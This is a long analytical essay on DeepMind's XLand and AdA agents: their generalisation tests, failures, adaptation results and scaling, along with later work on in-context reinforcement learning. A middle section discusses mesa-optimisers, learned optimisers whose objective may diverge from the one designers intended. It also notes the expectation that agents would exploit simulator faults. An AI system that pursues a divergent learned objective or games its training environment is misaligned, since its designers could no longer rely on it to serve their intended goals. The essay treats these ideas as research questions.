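In training, an agent's goal stayed the same for the whole game. Stooke and colleagues tested what happens when the goal changes partway through. They took 500 tasks from the test set, all with one-predicate goals and co-players that did nothing, and extended each game from the usual 900 timesteps to 1,350. The agent had one goal for the first 450 timesteps, which did not count, and a different goal for the remaining 900. For comparison, the researchers ran the same games but wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed.

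The two versions scored almost exactly the same. An agent that had pursued one goal for a minute did not get stuck on it when the goal changed. This is probably due to the network's structure, as the paper's appendix argues. The recurrent core never receives the goal, so the agent's memory doesn't have to change when the goal does.

The paper does not discuss a less favourable side of this result. The agent that kept its memory did no better than the one that had just lost it, even though it had already spent a minute in the arena and might have been expected to know where some of the objects were. Either it learned little in the first minute that helped with the second goal, or it made little use of what it had stored.

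### What the network represents

The agent stops rearranging cubes when its goal holds, so something in the network must distinguish rewarded states from unrewarded ones. To look for it, Stooke and colleagues recorded the activity of the recurrent core, the part that encodes the goal, and the output of the goal-attention module at 60 moments in each of 3,000 games. For each of these, they trained a Kohonen network, which arranges similar patterns of activity close together on a flat map. They trained it without labels, then coloured the map's 900 points according to facts about the game, such as whether the agent was holding something.

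The researchers counted a fact as represented if they could tell from the map's colours whether it was true in a given state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on states where the fact is true and states where it is false, so guessing scores 50%.

By this test, the recurrent core represented whether the agent was holding an object and whether the game was in its first or second half. The part that encodes the goal represented how many options the goal had, but that information did not reach the goal-attention output. The network also represented whether the agent was in a rewarded state. It did not represent the truth of every predicate in the goal, which suggests that it tracked only the option the agent was pursuing.

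The finding about reward, which the paper treats as significant, is real but less surprising than it sounds. The network had learned from the simulator's answers to predict which of its goal's predicates were true, and the reward follows from those predicates by simple logic. If the goal is "the purple sphere is near the black pyramid", a network that has learned to recognise this from images has nearly everything it needs to work out its reward. The LessWrong essay says this extra training signal "feels like cheating", and notes that it would be impossible with a much richer language for goals.

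The probe also can't distinguish a representation of reward from a representation of the goal being satisfied, because in XLand the agent is rewarded exactly when its goal is satisfied.

DeepMind's announcement puts the findings more strongly, describing the agents as "aware of the basics of their bodies and the passage of time". The evidence is that a classifier can detect from the network's activity whether the agent is holding something and whether the game is more than about half over.

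### Where the agents failed

The failures match what the training worlds lacked fairly closely. In the gap tasks, the agent has to build a ramp across a chasm that has no way out, but it walked into the chasm and stayed there for the rest of the game. No training world contained a place like this, so a fall had never delayed an agent for long. Stooke and colleagues say the agent assumes it cannot get trapped, but it may be more accurate to say that training had given it no reason to treat one drop differently from another. The paper does list some reward on the narrower of the two gaps.

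The agent also failed when a target was several floors up and each floor needed its own ramp. That fits the idea that its single ramps depended on lucky throws, since two or three lucky throws in a row, each in the right place, would be rare.

In "Make Follow Easy", the agent only had to walk to the right floor with the co-player following it, but it never scored. The paper attributes this to a missing theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. A simpler obstacle is that the agent couldn't see the co-player's goal, so it could only discover that the co-player was following it by moving around and watching. The agent would move cubes around until they fitted its goal, but it did nothing comparable with another player. Its training had given it little reason to, because co-players in ordinary XLand games have their own goals and seldom follow another player.

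*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* predicts that the agents would easily learn the tasks they failed if the training worlds included places that need a ramp, which is plausible for ramps. But it also concedes that the agents' abilities extend about as far as their training tasks do. The dispute over calling them "generally capable" is about whether their abilities extend further.

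### Half an hour of extra training

Stooke and colleagues next tested how quickly the final agent could learn a task it played badly. They trained it for another 100 million timesteps, or about 30 minutes of computing, on each of several hand-authored tasks. They used no population of agents and no task filter, and did not tune any settings. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch for the same 100 million timesteps.

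| Agent | Average share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
| Final agent, no extra training | 39% |
| Final agent, after 100 million extra timesteps | 77% |

No player can score the full 900 on a task where reaching the target takes time, so these shares understate how close each agent came to perfect play. In "Make Follow Easy", one of the successes, the agent went from never scoring to consistently leading its follower to the right floor.

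The 39% in the middle row is well below the agent's average of 65% on all 42 hand-authored tasks, so the researchers evidently picked tasks harder than usual for it. The paper also reports an average improvement of 340%, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 39% to 77% unless it is an average of each task's percentage gain. In such an average, a task that rises from 20 points to 400 counts for far more than one that rises from 400 to 800.

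The comparison with training from scratch is necessarily unequal. The final agent came to each task with some 200 billion timesteps of experience, and the extra training added 0.05% to that. The new agents had only as much experience as the extra training provided, and they lacked the task filter and self reward-play that had helped the first generation find any reward at all. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the tasks are beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. DeepMind's announcement overstates the result by claiming that agents trained from scratch cannot learn these tasks "at all", when the paper reports that they fail on most of them. The experiment does show that the agent's earlier training gave it skills it could quickly redirect. "Make Follow Easy" needs no physical skill beyond walking, so the agent lacked only experience of being rewarded for leading.

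### Thirteen versions of one agent

To see how behaviour towards other players changed during training, the team saved a copy of the fifth-generation agent every 10 billion timesteps. This gave 13 checkpoints, from barely trained to nearly finished. The team then paired each checkpoint with all 13 in both roles, for a total of 169 pairings. No checkpoint had trained against another, because their co-players in training came from earlier generations.

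In hide and seek, each pairing of checkpoints played once in each of 1,000 worlds. Later checkpoints were better in both roles, and the agent avoided a common problem in multi-player training, losing old skills while gaining new ones. At first only the hiders improved, and the earliest checkpoint remained the strongest seeker. Then the hiders stalled while the seekers improved, and the lead changed several more times. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents of 2019 had shown a similar alternation, but they had trained against each other, unlike these checkpoints. Stooke and colleagues suppose that the agent learned the relevant skills in other games, such as those in which it had to see a player that was not hiding.

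The conflict-avoidance experiment gave one player a choice:

$$\begin{aligned}
g_1 &= \text{on(purple sphere, orange floor)} \vee \text{on(yellow sphere, orange floor)}\\
g_2 &= \text{on(yellow sphere, grey floor)}
\end{aligned}$$

Player 1 could use either sphere, but player 2 needed the yellow one. The spheres were equally far from the players, so the only apparent reason for player 1 to prefer purple was to stay out of player 2's way. Later checkpoints chose purple more often, though on average this did not earn them more reward. Early checkpoints, which did not avoid the conflict, earned less and less as their opponents improved.

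This is weaker evidence than the hide-and-seek result. The paper's main text describes 1,000 worlds for each experiment, but according to its appendix, this one used a single world, played 1,000 times by each pairing. Player 1 couldn't see that player 2 needed the yellow sphere and would have had to infer it from player 2's movements. Later checkpoints could have made much the same choices if training had simply biased them toward purple spheres, or toward that side of this arena. Swapping the colours would have been an easy way to check for this.

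The third experiment was an XLand version of Chicken, a standard game in the study of conflict. Each player either cooperates or tries to dominate. Dominating a cooperative opponent pays best, but if both try it, both get nothing. The paper gives these payoffs, with the first number in each pair for player 1:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
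| **Player 1 dominates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

To cooperate, a player had to make sure its opponent could see the yellow pyramid. To dominate, it had to see the pyramid itself while its opponent could not. Each option also depended on which other objects had a clear line between them. Checkpoints from later in training cooperated more when they played against copies of themselves, and dominated more when they played against very early checkpoints.

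The game's design gives reasons to doubt that the agent learned to cooperate with its equals and exploit weaker players. The 2 in the table is the number of options a player has for dominating, not a reward of two points. XLand's reward never exceeds 1 per timestep, so a player that dominates gets no more per timestep than one that cooperates. This removes the temptation that makes Chicken a dilemma. Mutual cooperation also requires less arranging of objects than the mixed outcomes do, because the same arrangement works for both players, whereas a cooperator and a dominator need two different pairs of objects in place.

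The behaviour towards weak opponents also has a mechanical explanation. An early checkpoint that moves around clumsily may seldom look at the yellow pyramid. This makes it easy for its opponent to dominate but hard to cooperate, since cooperation requires the checkpoint to look at the pyramid. The paper suggests a milder version of this explanation, that cooperating with a less capable agent may be harder.

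The experiment shows that two well-trained copies of the agent increasingly ended up in states that rewarded them both. It provides no evidence that either copy gave up reward for the other's sake or predicted what the other would do. DeepMind itself cautions that it is "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in the agents' behaviour, and that caution applies here.

### The reception in 2021

The announcement started a long argument about how fast AI was moving on LessWrong, a site where many people who work on AI safety write. Daniel Kokotajlo opened the discussion with a post. *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) compared the agents to GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. Kokotajlo expected that two more papers and a few more orders of magnitude of computing would produce an agent as far beyond these as GPT-3 was beyond GPT-1.

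The agents' small size encouraged this view. Participants in the LessWrong thread cited an estimate by Marius Hobbhahn that the network had 3.5 million parameters, fewer than a fruit fly has synapses. Anson Ho put the training at about $7.8\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations:

$$8\ \text{chips}\times 4.2\times10^{14}\ \text{per second}\times 0.1\times 32\ \text{agents}\times 7.3\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}.$$

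The 0.1 is a guess at how much of the chips' capacity the training used, and the 32 is a guess based on an earlier paper about populations of agents. One comparison in the XLand paper used eight agents, which would make the total a quarter as large. The LessWrong essay cites a very rough estimate that the training cost half a million dollars. It describes the result as "probably significantly stupider than a mouse" but perhaps the first artificial agent worth comparing with one. One participant in the thread, when asked for a forecast of AI timelines, answered 50% by 2030. Another worried that the agents might already deserve moral consideration.

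A sceptic in the same discussion listed three limits. The physics was the same in every task, so the agent never had to learn how a new world works. The goals used only "and", "or" and "not". On some tasks, the agent seemed to try vaguely relevant things until one worked, which the sceptic considered less impressive than planning. Another commenter replied that it is hard for an agent to learn to try things with the right objects, to do this only when it has no better idea, and to stop as soon as it succeeds. A defender of the results offered to bet that larger agents trained for longer would cope with richer logic in the goals. The sceptic was tempted, but doubted that anyone except DeepMind could run the test.

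Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposed an explanation for why the agents generalised in *Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021), an issue of the Alignment Newsletter. As a first approximation, Shah suggested, a network copes with new values of a feature only if that feature varied widely in training. XLand varied the goals and the terrain, so its agents could handle new goals and new terrain. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents always had the same goal and did not adapt quickly to other tasks. Shah thought readers were likely to make too much of the XLand result, and predicted that the agents would fail in any environment that did not closely resemble XLand and at any goal that XLand's predicates can't express.

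In the test worlds, the goal language can express "move all the pyramids near each other", which Shah gave as an example of an inexpressible goal. These worlds contain exactly one pyramid of each colour, so a single option can combine the three predicates needed, which are black near purple, purple near yellow, and black near yellow. The sceptic's complaint about logic is also somewhat weaker, because with a short, fixed list of objects, "all" and "some" reduce to "and" and "or". "All" and "some" would matter in worlds where the number of objects varies.

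Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner wanted measurements before taking a side. In *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization*, they suggested experiments on how an agent's ability to generalise depends on the complexity of the problems it faces. They thought this dependence was the main difference between such agents and language models, which face the same problem however large they get.

Five years on, the prediction of rapid progress towards general agents has proved more accurate than the prediction of how it would happen. DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, was far more adaptable, and XLand 2.0 addressed the sceptic's first objection by changing the rules from task to task. But AdA's skills were still limited to one simulated domain, consistent with Shah's rule. Much broader agents came from language models trained on human text, whereas XLand's agents learned only from experience they generated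 themselves.

A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, who had worked on OpenAI's Safety Gym environments, came closest to predicting this outcome. The commenter was pessimistic about XLand's approach, expecting that realistic simulators would cost too much, that agents would learn to exploit the simulators' faults, and that every agent would have to learn about the world from scratch. The commenter also doubted that anyone could express human values in XLand's goal language, and suggested building a pretrained language model into the agent and giving it goals in ordinary words. SIMA 2, the Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial video games, works much this way.

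## Agents that adapt by trial and error within minutes

Some tasks force the player to guess on its first attempt. In "3 spheres jumbled", a task that DeepMind wrote for XLand 2.0, holding one of three spheres produces the object the player needs, but the player has ten seconds and can reach only one sphere. DeepMind also wrote four "Same signature" tasks that look identical at the start, with the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules. One requires the player to bring together two objects of the same colour, another requires it to trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules make the task unsolvable. No player can tell which of the four tasks it is facing until it has tried something.

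The 2021 agents got one attempt at each task. DeepMind used its Adaptive Agent (AdA), from January 2023, to measure few-shot adaptation, an agent's ability to improve over the next few attempts.

### Learning with fixed weights

During training, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of AdA's network over several weeks. The weights then stay fixed, and AdA learns during play only by updating its memory of what it has seen and done and the rewards it has received. This approach, called memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, dates from 2016.

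An episode gives the agent $k$ trials at one task, and its memory lasts for the whole episode. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the reward from the whole episode:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{m,k}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k\,T_m}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

Here $m$ is the task, $T_m$ is the number of timesteps in each of its trials, and $h_t$ is everything the agent remembers from the episode so far. For AdA, $k$ varied from 1 to 6.

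Training rewards learning within an episode, even though this formula has no term for it. A policy that tries a pair of objects in the first trial, remembers the result and uses it in the second gets more reward over the episode than a policy that forgets. Training therefore favors weights that make the policy store and use such results. Because the hidden rules differ from task to task, the weights must encode a way of finding the answers rather than the answers themselves.

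### Inside the agent

Like the 2021 agents, AdA acts 7.5 times a second and receives a first-person image, its goal and its previous action. Unlike them, it also receives its previous reward, any production rules the task reveals, the number of trials remaining and the time left.

The memory is a Transformer-XL, a version of the network design behind large language models. It uses attention, which compares the present with stored records of the past and draws on the most relevant ones. Each of its six layers keeps records of the last 300 timesteps. Since the records in one layer contain information from the layer below, the memory can in principle reach back 1,800 timesteps, or four minutes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares this design with an ordinary recurrent network of the same total size, which compresses the past into a single summary. The recurrent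 network failed to adapt. Giving it attention over 64 stored summaries made up most of the difference.

The training algorithm, Muesli, makes the network predict rewards, future value and its own action probabilities for the present and the next four timesteps. The error it reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\Big[(\hat r_i-r_{t+i})^2+(\hat v_i-G_{t+i})^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{target}}_{t+i}\,\|\,\hat\pi_i\big)\Big],$$

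where hats mark predictions, $G$ is an estimate of the reward still to come, and KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The target policy is the current one with more weight on actions that turned out better than expected. Muesli uses these predictions to train the network. When AdA plays, it draws its action straight from the policy, and no part of the program searches through imagined futures.

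The single-player AdA has 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the Transformer. It trained for 100 billion timesteps, which would take more than 400 years in real time. Training took four weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, plus a week to train a smaller agent as AdA's teacher. AdA was still improving when training ended.

### Wrong Pair Disappears, trial by trial

In "Wrong pair disappears", the player must find out which pair of objects produces the black cube it needs. Visibility is limited, and the terrain has drops that the player can't climb back up. Each trial lasts 20 seconds.

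In a typical recording, AdA combines the wrong pair of objects in its first trial. The objects vanish and it scores 0. In the second trial, it combines the right pair, picks up the resulting black cube and scores 13. In the third, it does the same by a more efficient route and scores 16. If each point is one timestep, AdA holds the cube for about two of the third trial's 20 seconds and spends most of the rest getting it.

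DeepMind says its recordings show common patterns but don't represent every episode. This recording alone would be weak evidence, because a player with no memory that picked a pair at random each time would fail and then succeed in a quarter of episodes. The average over 50 repetitions is better evidence, and it rises with the number of trials. With eight trials, AdA's score in the last trial is close to that of a copy of AdA trained on the test tasks.

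The team calls this behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". AdA changes what it tries based on what happened, but it doesn't appear to plan its experiments around how many trials it has. Its first-trial scores on the test tasks are almost identical whether it has one trial or eight. An agent that gave up early reward for information would score lower in the first of eight trials than in a single trial. The team suggests that giving up early reward may never be worthwhile in XLand 2.0, or that training discouraged it by rewarding every trial and discounting later ones.

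### Results on new tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives these results for the 1,000 generated test tasks, as a percentage of what the further-trained copy earned:

| | First attempt | Thirteenth trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 4% | 61% |

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks, with the largest gain between the first and second trials. It had never trained with more than six trials, so it had to generalize its method to handle thirteen. Learning to adapt did not reduce its performance on the first trial, where it did as well as an otherwise identical agent trained on single trials.

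Each score is divided by the copy's highest last-trial reward across all trial counts up to thirteen. That reward is only an estimate of the maximum, so a score can exceed 100%. The test tasks also came from the generator used in training, and AdA had seen their kinds of rule before, though not their particular combinations of goals and rules.

Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 kept improving for longer, and a memory four times as long helped further, extending adaptation to episodes of more than half an hour. The longer memory did not help agents trained on only up to six trials, because they had never learned to use it.

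### People on the same tasks

To compare AdA with humans, DeepMind recruited 100 players and gave each 23 practice tasks before the 30 single-player hand-authored tasks. A person can't forget a task and start again, so each player was given each task once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials. The players saw a sharper image than AdA did and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial.

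AdA and the players improved with practice at a similar rate. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also rescaled each group's results by that group's own lowest and highest scores. This removes any difference in how well the two groups played and compares only how quickly they improved. On this scale, AdA's curve lies above the human one. The paper's claim that AdA adapts "as quickly as humans" is fair if it refers to the number of trials needed on these 30 tasks. It does not mean that AdA can learn whatever a person can, and AdA had centuries of practice in XLand, while the players had practised on 23 tasks.

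People and AdA differed more on individual tasks. People could solve "Spacer tool", but AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects together by pushing them with a third, because touching either one destroys it. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. Only AdA could solve the version of "Small workstation" with visible rules. The player has to combine eight objects on top of a tall plateau without knocking them off, and people probably struggled with the fine control.

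AdA also fails at a much simpler task, "Object permanence: yellow cube". The player sees a yellow cube at the start, loses sight of it, and comes to a fork where the right-hand path leads to the cube. AdA tends to take the left path, earns nothing, and takes it again in the next trial. It might have learned to prefer the left, or the black cube on that side. Either way, several failures in a row did not overcome a habit from training, even though there were only two paths.

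AdA reliably went right after a demonstration, in which a human expert controlled the avatar for the first trial while AdA received the observations as usual. AdA did this from the second trial on, although it had never trained on expert demonstrations. Across the hand-authored tasks, demonstrations by a further-trained agent also raised AdA's median score, though not to the demonstrator's level. They worked well for short routes and for solutions with one or two rules, but when a solution had three or more rules, AdA usually remembered only some of the steps. In a test on six tasks, human demonstrations did not enable AdA to do anything it couldn't do before.

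### Two players

DeepMind trained a separate, larger agent on an equal mix of single-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players have the same goal. It improved with practice on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. To see whether the players were sharing the work, the team tested them on 216 tasks that one player could complete alone. On these tasks, two copies of the agent did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random.

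The team concludes that the copies divide the labour. That is plausible, but a random partner can also hinder the agent, for example by triggering a rule that destroys something the agent needs. A partner that stood still would have made a cleaner comparison.

"Pass over the wall repeatedly" is better evidence, because no player can complete it alone. An opaque wall separates the two players, and they must pass three objects over it in a particular order. Two copies of the agent scored higher with more trials. According to the team, such pairs explore at first, sometimes separately and sometimes together, and once they find a solution they coordinate and divide the work to carry it out faster. Each copy still had the advantage of a partner with the same habits, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent can coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

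### Model size, memory and tasks

The team trained agents with between 6 million and 265 million Transformer parameters. Larger ones did better, especially on their weaker tasks and when they had more trials. Plotted on suitable logarithmic scales, the results lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

$$1-\text{score}\approx c\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of Transformer parameters and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Each doubling of the network would then remove the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. The paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude, but 265 million is only 44 times 6 million, so the formula is a loose guide to what a much larger agent would do.

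Those agents trained for equal numbers of timesteps, which favours large networks because each of their timesteps takes more computation. With equal computation, the best size was about 57 million Transformer parameters, and larger networks performed worse. The team suspects that its chips ran the large networks inefficiently during play. When it counted only the computation for updating the weights, larger networks still performed better.

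Agents continued to improve as the nominal reach of their memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 timesteps, even though five trials last at most 1,500. Memory only reaches that far if old information survives being passed up through the layers, and direct access to the records evidently works better.

Agents also scored higher on new tasks when they trained on a larger pool of tasks. The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with one of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The larger pool improved scores more for a Transformer with 75 million parameters than for one with 23 million, which suggests that large networks overfit more easily to a small pool.

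Trained from scratch, the 265-million-parameter Transformer did much worse than the 23-million-parameter one. It clearly outperformed the smaller network when it also learned to imitate a trained 23-million-parameter agent for its first 4 billion timesteps, a method called distillation. The team's general explanation for why distillation helps is that early training can leave a network with harmful representations. That probably explains this result too, but the experiments don't show why such representations would affect large networks more.

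Most of these results, like the comparison of ways to choose tasks, come from one training run per version. When the team trained a small version of AdA from five random starting points, the standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04. This makes large effects, such as the benefit of attention, more credible, but it is weaker evidence for small differences or for results from the largest networks, whose variation the team did not measure.

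### Is AdA a learned optimiser?

Training is a search for weights that earn high reward. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have asked whether this search could produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named such a network a mesa-optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Its objective would be whatever happened to work in training and might differ from the one the designers specified.

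Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so. They thought meta-reinforcement learning, which AdA later used, came closer to producing mesa-optimisers than any other research of the time.

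Some readers concerned with AI safety took AdA for a clear example of a learned optimiser. If "search" loosely covers any fast learning, AdA qualifies almost automatically. Under the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, the question is open, because at least three mechanisms could produce the scores of 0, 13 and 16 in "Wrong pair disappears". AdA might follow a learned rule of thumb, such as trying a different pair if two objects vanished and no reward came. It might keep track of which hidden rules are still possible and have a learned response to each state of knowledge. Or it might imagine several courses of action, predict their results and choose the best. Only the third mechanism would make AdA an optimiser under the 2019 definition.

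For very simple tasks there is good evidence of the knowledge-tracking mechanism. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with ideal players on ten prediction tasks and four bandits. (Vladimir Mikulik is also an author of the 2019 paper.) A Bayes-optimal player knows how common each kind of task is, updates its beliefs correctly after every observation, and explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. Take a bandit with two levers, each with an unknown chance of paying out. If all chances are equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance for a lever after $s$ wins and $f$ losses is

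$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

After three wins and one loss on the left lever, its estimated chance of winning is 4/6, compared with 1/2 for the untried right lever. The ideal player may still try the right lever, because what it learns could improve its later choices. To play perfectly, it needs only the number of wins and losses on each lever and a rule that converts those four counts into a choice.

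After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from ideal play. Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether they could translate a network's internal states into the ideal player's, and vice versa, and still get the right outputs. Translating the network's states into the ideal player's worked very well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give an ideal player the same evidence, but they can leave a network in two different states.

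These networks learned how to learn, and they explored sensibly. But counting wins and looking up a response doesn't involve searching through plans, so a network can learn a learning algorithm without learning to be an optimiser.

The result doesn't transfer directly to AdA. Nobody can calculate ideal play in XLand 2.0, and Mikulik and colleagues expect a match only when training converges and the network can represent the ideal policy. AdA's training had not converged, and its repeated left turns look far from ideal. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) adds that even ideal play in this sense may be undesirable where safety matters, because an agent that plays this way is indifferent to risk and treats ignorance like any other uncertainty. AdA had little reason to learn caution in XLand, where a ruined trial wasted at most 40 seconds.

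*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later looked inside a different agent, one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure, but the evidence indicates that it learned both. It seems to represent sequences of future pushes and their consequences, and to search among them. This is the best reason to think that ordinary reinforcement learning could have produced search in AdA too. But Sokoban is fully visible and perfectly predictable, which makes planning much easier than in a first-person world with hidden rules.

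Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied an agent closer to AdA because it adapts to new mazes through a Transformer's memory. It is much smaller, with three layers, and it learned by copying optimal actions, not from reward. After encountering the reward once in a new 5-by-5 grid, it usually went almost straight to it. Even when its memory contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. Fang and Rajan found neither standard planning with a model nor the standard gradual updating of values. The network did part of the calculation while storing its experiences and retrieved the results when it had to act. If AdA works in a similar way, there may be no clear answer to whether it "searches".

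DeepMind published no comparable study of AdA's network. AdA's results strongly support calling it a learned learning algorithm, but there is only circumstantial evidence that it is a learned optimiser.

### In-context reinforcement learning since 2023

This kind of work is now usually called in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it by a policy that depends on a context, typically the record of recent play, and improves as the context grows while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual explanation is that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm each time it processes its input.

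An earlier DeepMind result shows why that explanation needs checking. In 2022 the company trained a Transformer on the learning histories of other agents, and the network then appeared to improve at new tasks by itself. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a LessWrong post, describes how its author first took this as strong evidence of a mesa-optimiser, then had doubts after a closer reading. The discussion there suggests the network may have relied on an easy heuristic, copying its previous run when that had gone well. The same heuristic could explain some of AdA's later trials, though not its switch to a different pair after a failure.

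Theory has since shown that the usual explanation can be literally true in small cases. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) constructed weights with which a simplified Transformer block carries out textbook algorithms that improve a policy from reward. They also proved that training from a suitable nearby starting point converges to such weights, and the networks they trained on small random tasks developed the predicted structure. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers, so there is a stronger case for calling such a network an optimiser than for one that tallies wins. But Liang and Lai trained their networks to imitate a teacher that was already running the algorithm. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the theory as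 much less developed for networks trained by reinforcement learning, as AdA was.

Many experiments remain far smaller than AdA's. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses a simulated robot arm and Dark Room, a 10-by-10 grid with one hidden goal square. The agent trains with the goal in 80 of the squares and is tested with it in the other 20. Other projects have increased the variety of tasks. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, which, like AdA, involved training a Transformer on a vast number of generated tasks with random rules and rewards, but OmniRL's tasks had only discrete states. XLand-100B is a large open dataset for such training.

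The larger change is the move to language models, which already adapt to examples in their input. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that they are in-context reinforcement learners, but acknowledges that in earlier bandit experiments they often needed special help and still lost to standard algorithms. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (October 2026), however, finds that the most direct method, which puts a model's past attempts and their rewards into its input as plain text, is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. The difference matters most after a failure, because an imitator may repeat the failed moves that a learner guided by reward should avoid.

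AdA's designers dealt with this problem by training the agent to adapt, and researchers now do the same with language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) presents ORBIT, a method that gives a language model several consecutive attempts at a game and trains it on the total reward. The training games include Minesweeper and Blackjack, and the test games include Mastermind and a maze. The games differ in their rules and best strategies, so the model has to work out each new one as it plays.

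Researchers now also use hidden rules to test language models on something they can't have read about. In June 2026 the British research agency ARIA (2026) described Albert, a system in which several AI agents divide up scientific work. One makes observations, another proposes hypotheses, a third runs the tools, a fourth condenses the record into a memory, and a director oversees them. The researchers ran Albert with different frontier models in five virtual worlds whose laws differ from Earth's, including worlds for chemistry, genetics and physics. As in XLand 2.0, the agents could discover the laws only by experimenting.

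## Open and cheaper versions of XLand

DeepMind published papers, videos and short descriptions of the hand-authored tasks, but not XLand itself. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that XLand therefore couldn't serve as a benchmark. *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning* (Brennan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) noted that neither XLand nor XLand 2.0 was open source, so other researchers couldn't build on the results or check them.

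An outsider would need DeepMind's agents as well as the simulator to reproduce the published scores, because DeepMind measured the scores against those agents.

A second obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each 2021 agent trained on eight TPUv3 chips at about 50,000 timesteps a second. At that rate, a final-generation agent needs 46 days, or about 8,900 chip-hours, to complete its 200 billion timesteps, and the method trains several agents at once. Training AdA and its teacher took 64 chips for five weeks, or about 54,000 chip-hours, for one successful run, excluding the paper's many comparison runs.

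### A copy in Unity

The closest open copy is OpenXLand, which Brennan and colleagues built on Unity, the game engine used for XLand. As in XLand, the agent sees a 3D world of platforms and ramps in first person and earns a point for every timestep in which its goal is met. The package includes six million worlds and six million sets of production rules, sorted by difficulty, which make 36 trillion combinations. A rule can have several conditions, which XLand 2.0 did not allow. But rules can't yet depend on what is in view of a player or object, the program can't show the agent which rules apply, and the training scripts include no teacher or automatic curriculum.

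The proposed test for OpenXLand is stricter than DeepMind's. It removes every task containing certain objects from training, so each test task involves an object the agent has never handled. DeepMind withheld particular games and worlds, but no type of object. Brennan and colleagues trained one standard algorithm as a baseline and did not have time to repeat the run. OpenXLand gives researchers access to an XLand-like environment, but training agents like AdA still takes a lot of computing, which Brennan and colleagues list as an important limitation. PyPI's *ICLand* also aims to recreate XLand, using JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on AI chips.

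### XLand on a grid

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation needed by replacing the 3D world with a flat grid of tiles containing one to nine rooms. The agent can step forward, turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or open a door. It carries one object at a time and sees only the tiles around it, each as a pair of numbers for its type and colour.

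Goals and production rules work much as they do in XLand 2.0. In one task, the goal is to have a red circle next to a green circle, but the trial starts without a red circle. If the agent puts a blue pyramid next to a purple square, both disappear and a red circle takes their place. If the purple square ends up next to a yellow circle instead, the task becomes unsolvable until the next trial.

This is harder than XLand 2.0 in two respects. The main experiments hide the goal as well as the rules, so the agent has to work out the goal from its reward. The objects also start in new random positions each time, so the agent can reuse what it learned about the rules but not the route it took.

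Like XLand 2.0's, the task generator starts from the goal and adds a chain of rules that lead to it. A rule uses at most two objects, so the number of rules can at most double at each level, and a chain of depth $d$ has at most

$$2+4+\dots+2^d = 2^{d+1}-2$$

rules. The generator then adds dead-end rules, as in XLand 2.0. There are four benchmarks of a million tasks each, and the two hardest also come in versions with three million.

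| Benchmark | Depth | Dead-end rules | Most rules in one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | up to 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | up to 3 | 9 |
| High | 3 | up to 4 | 18 |

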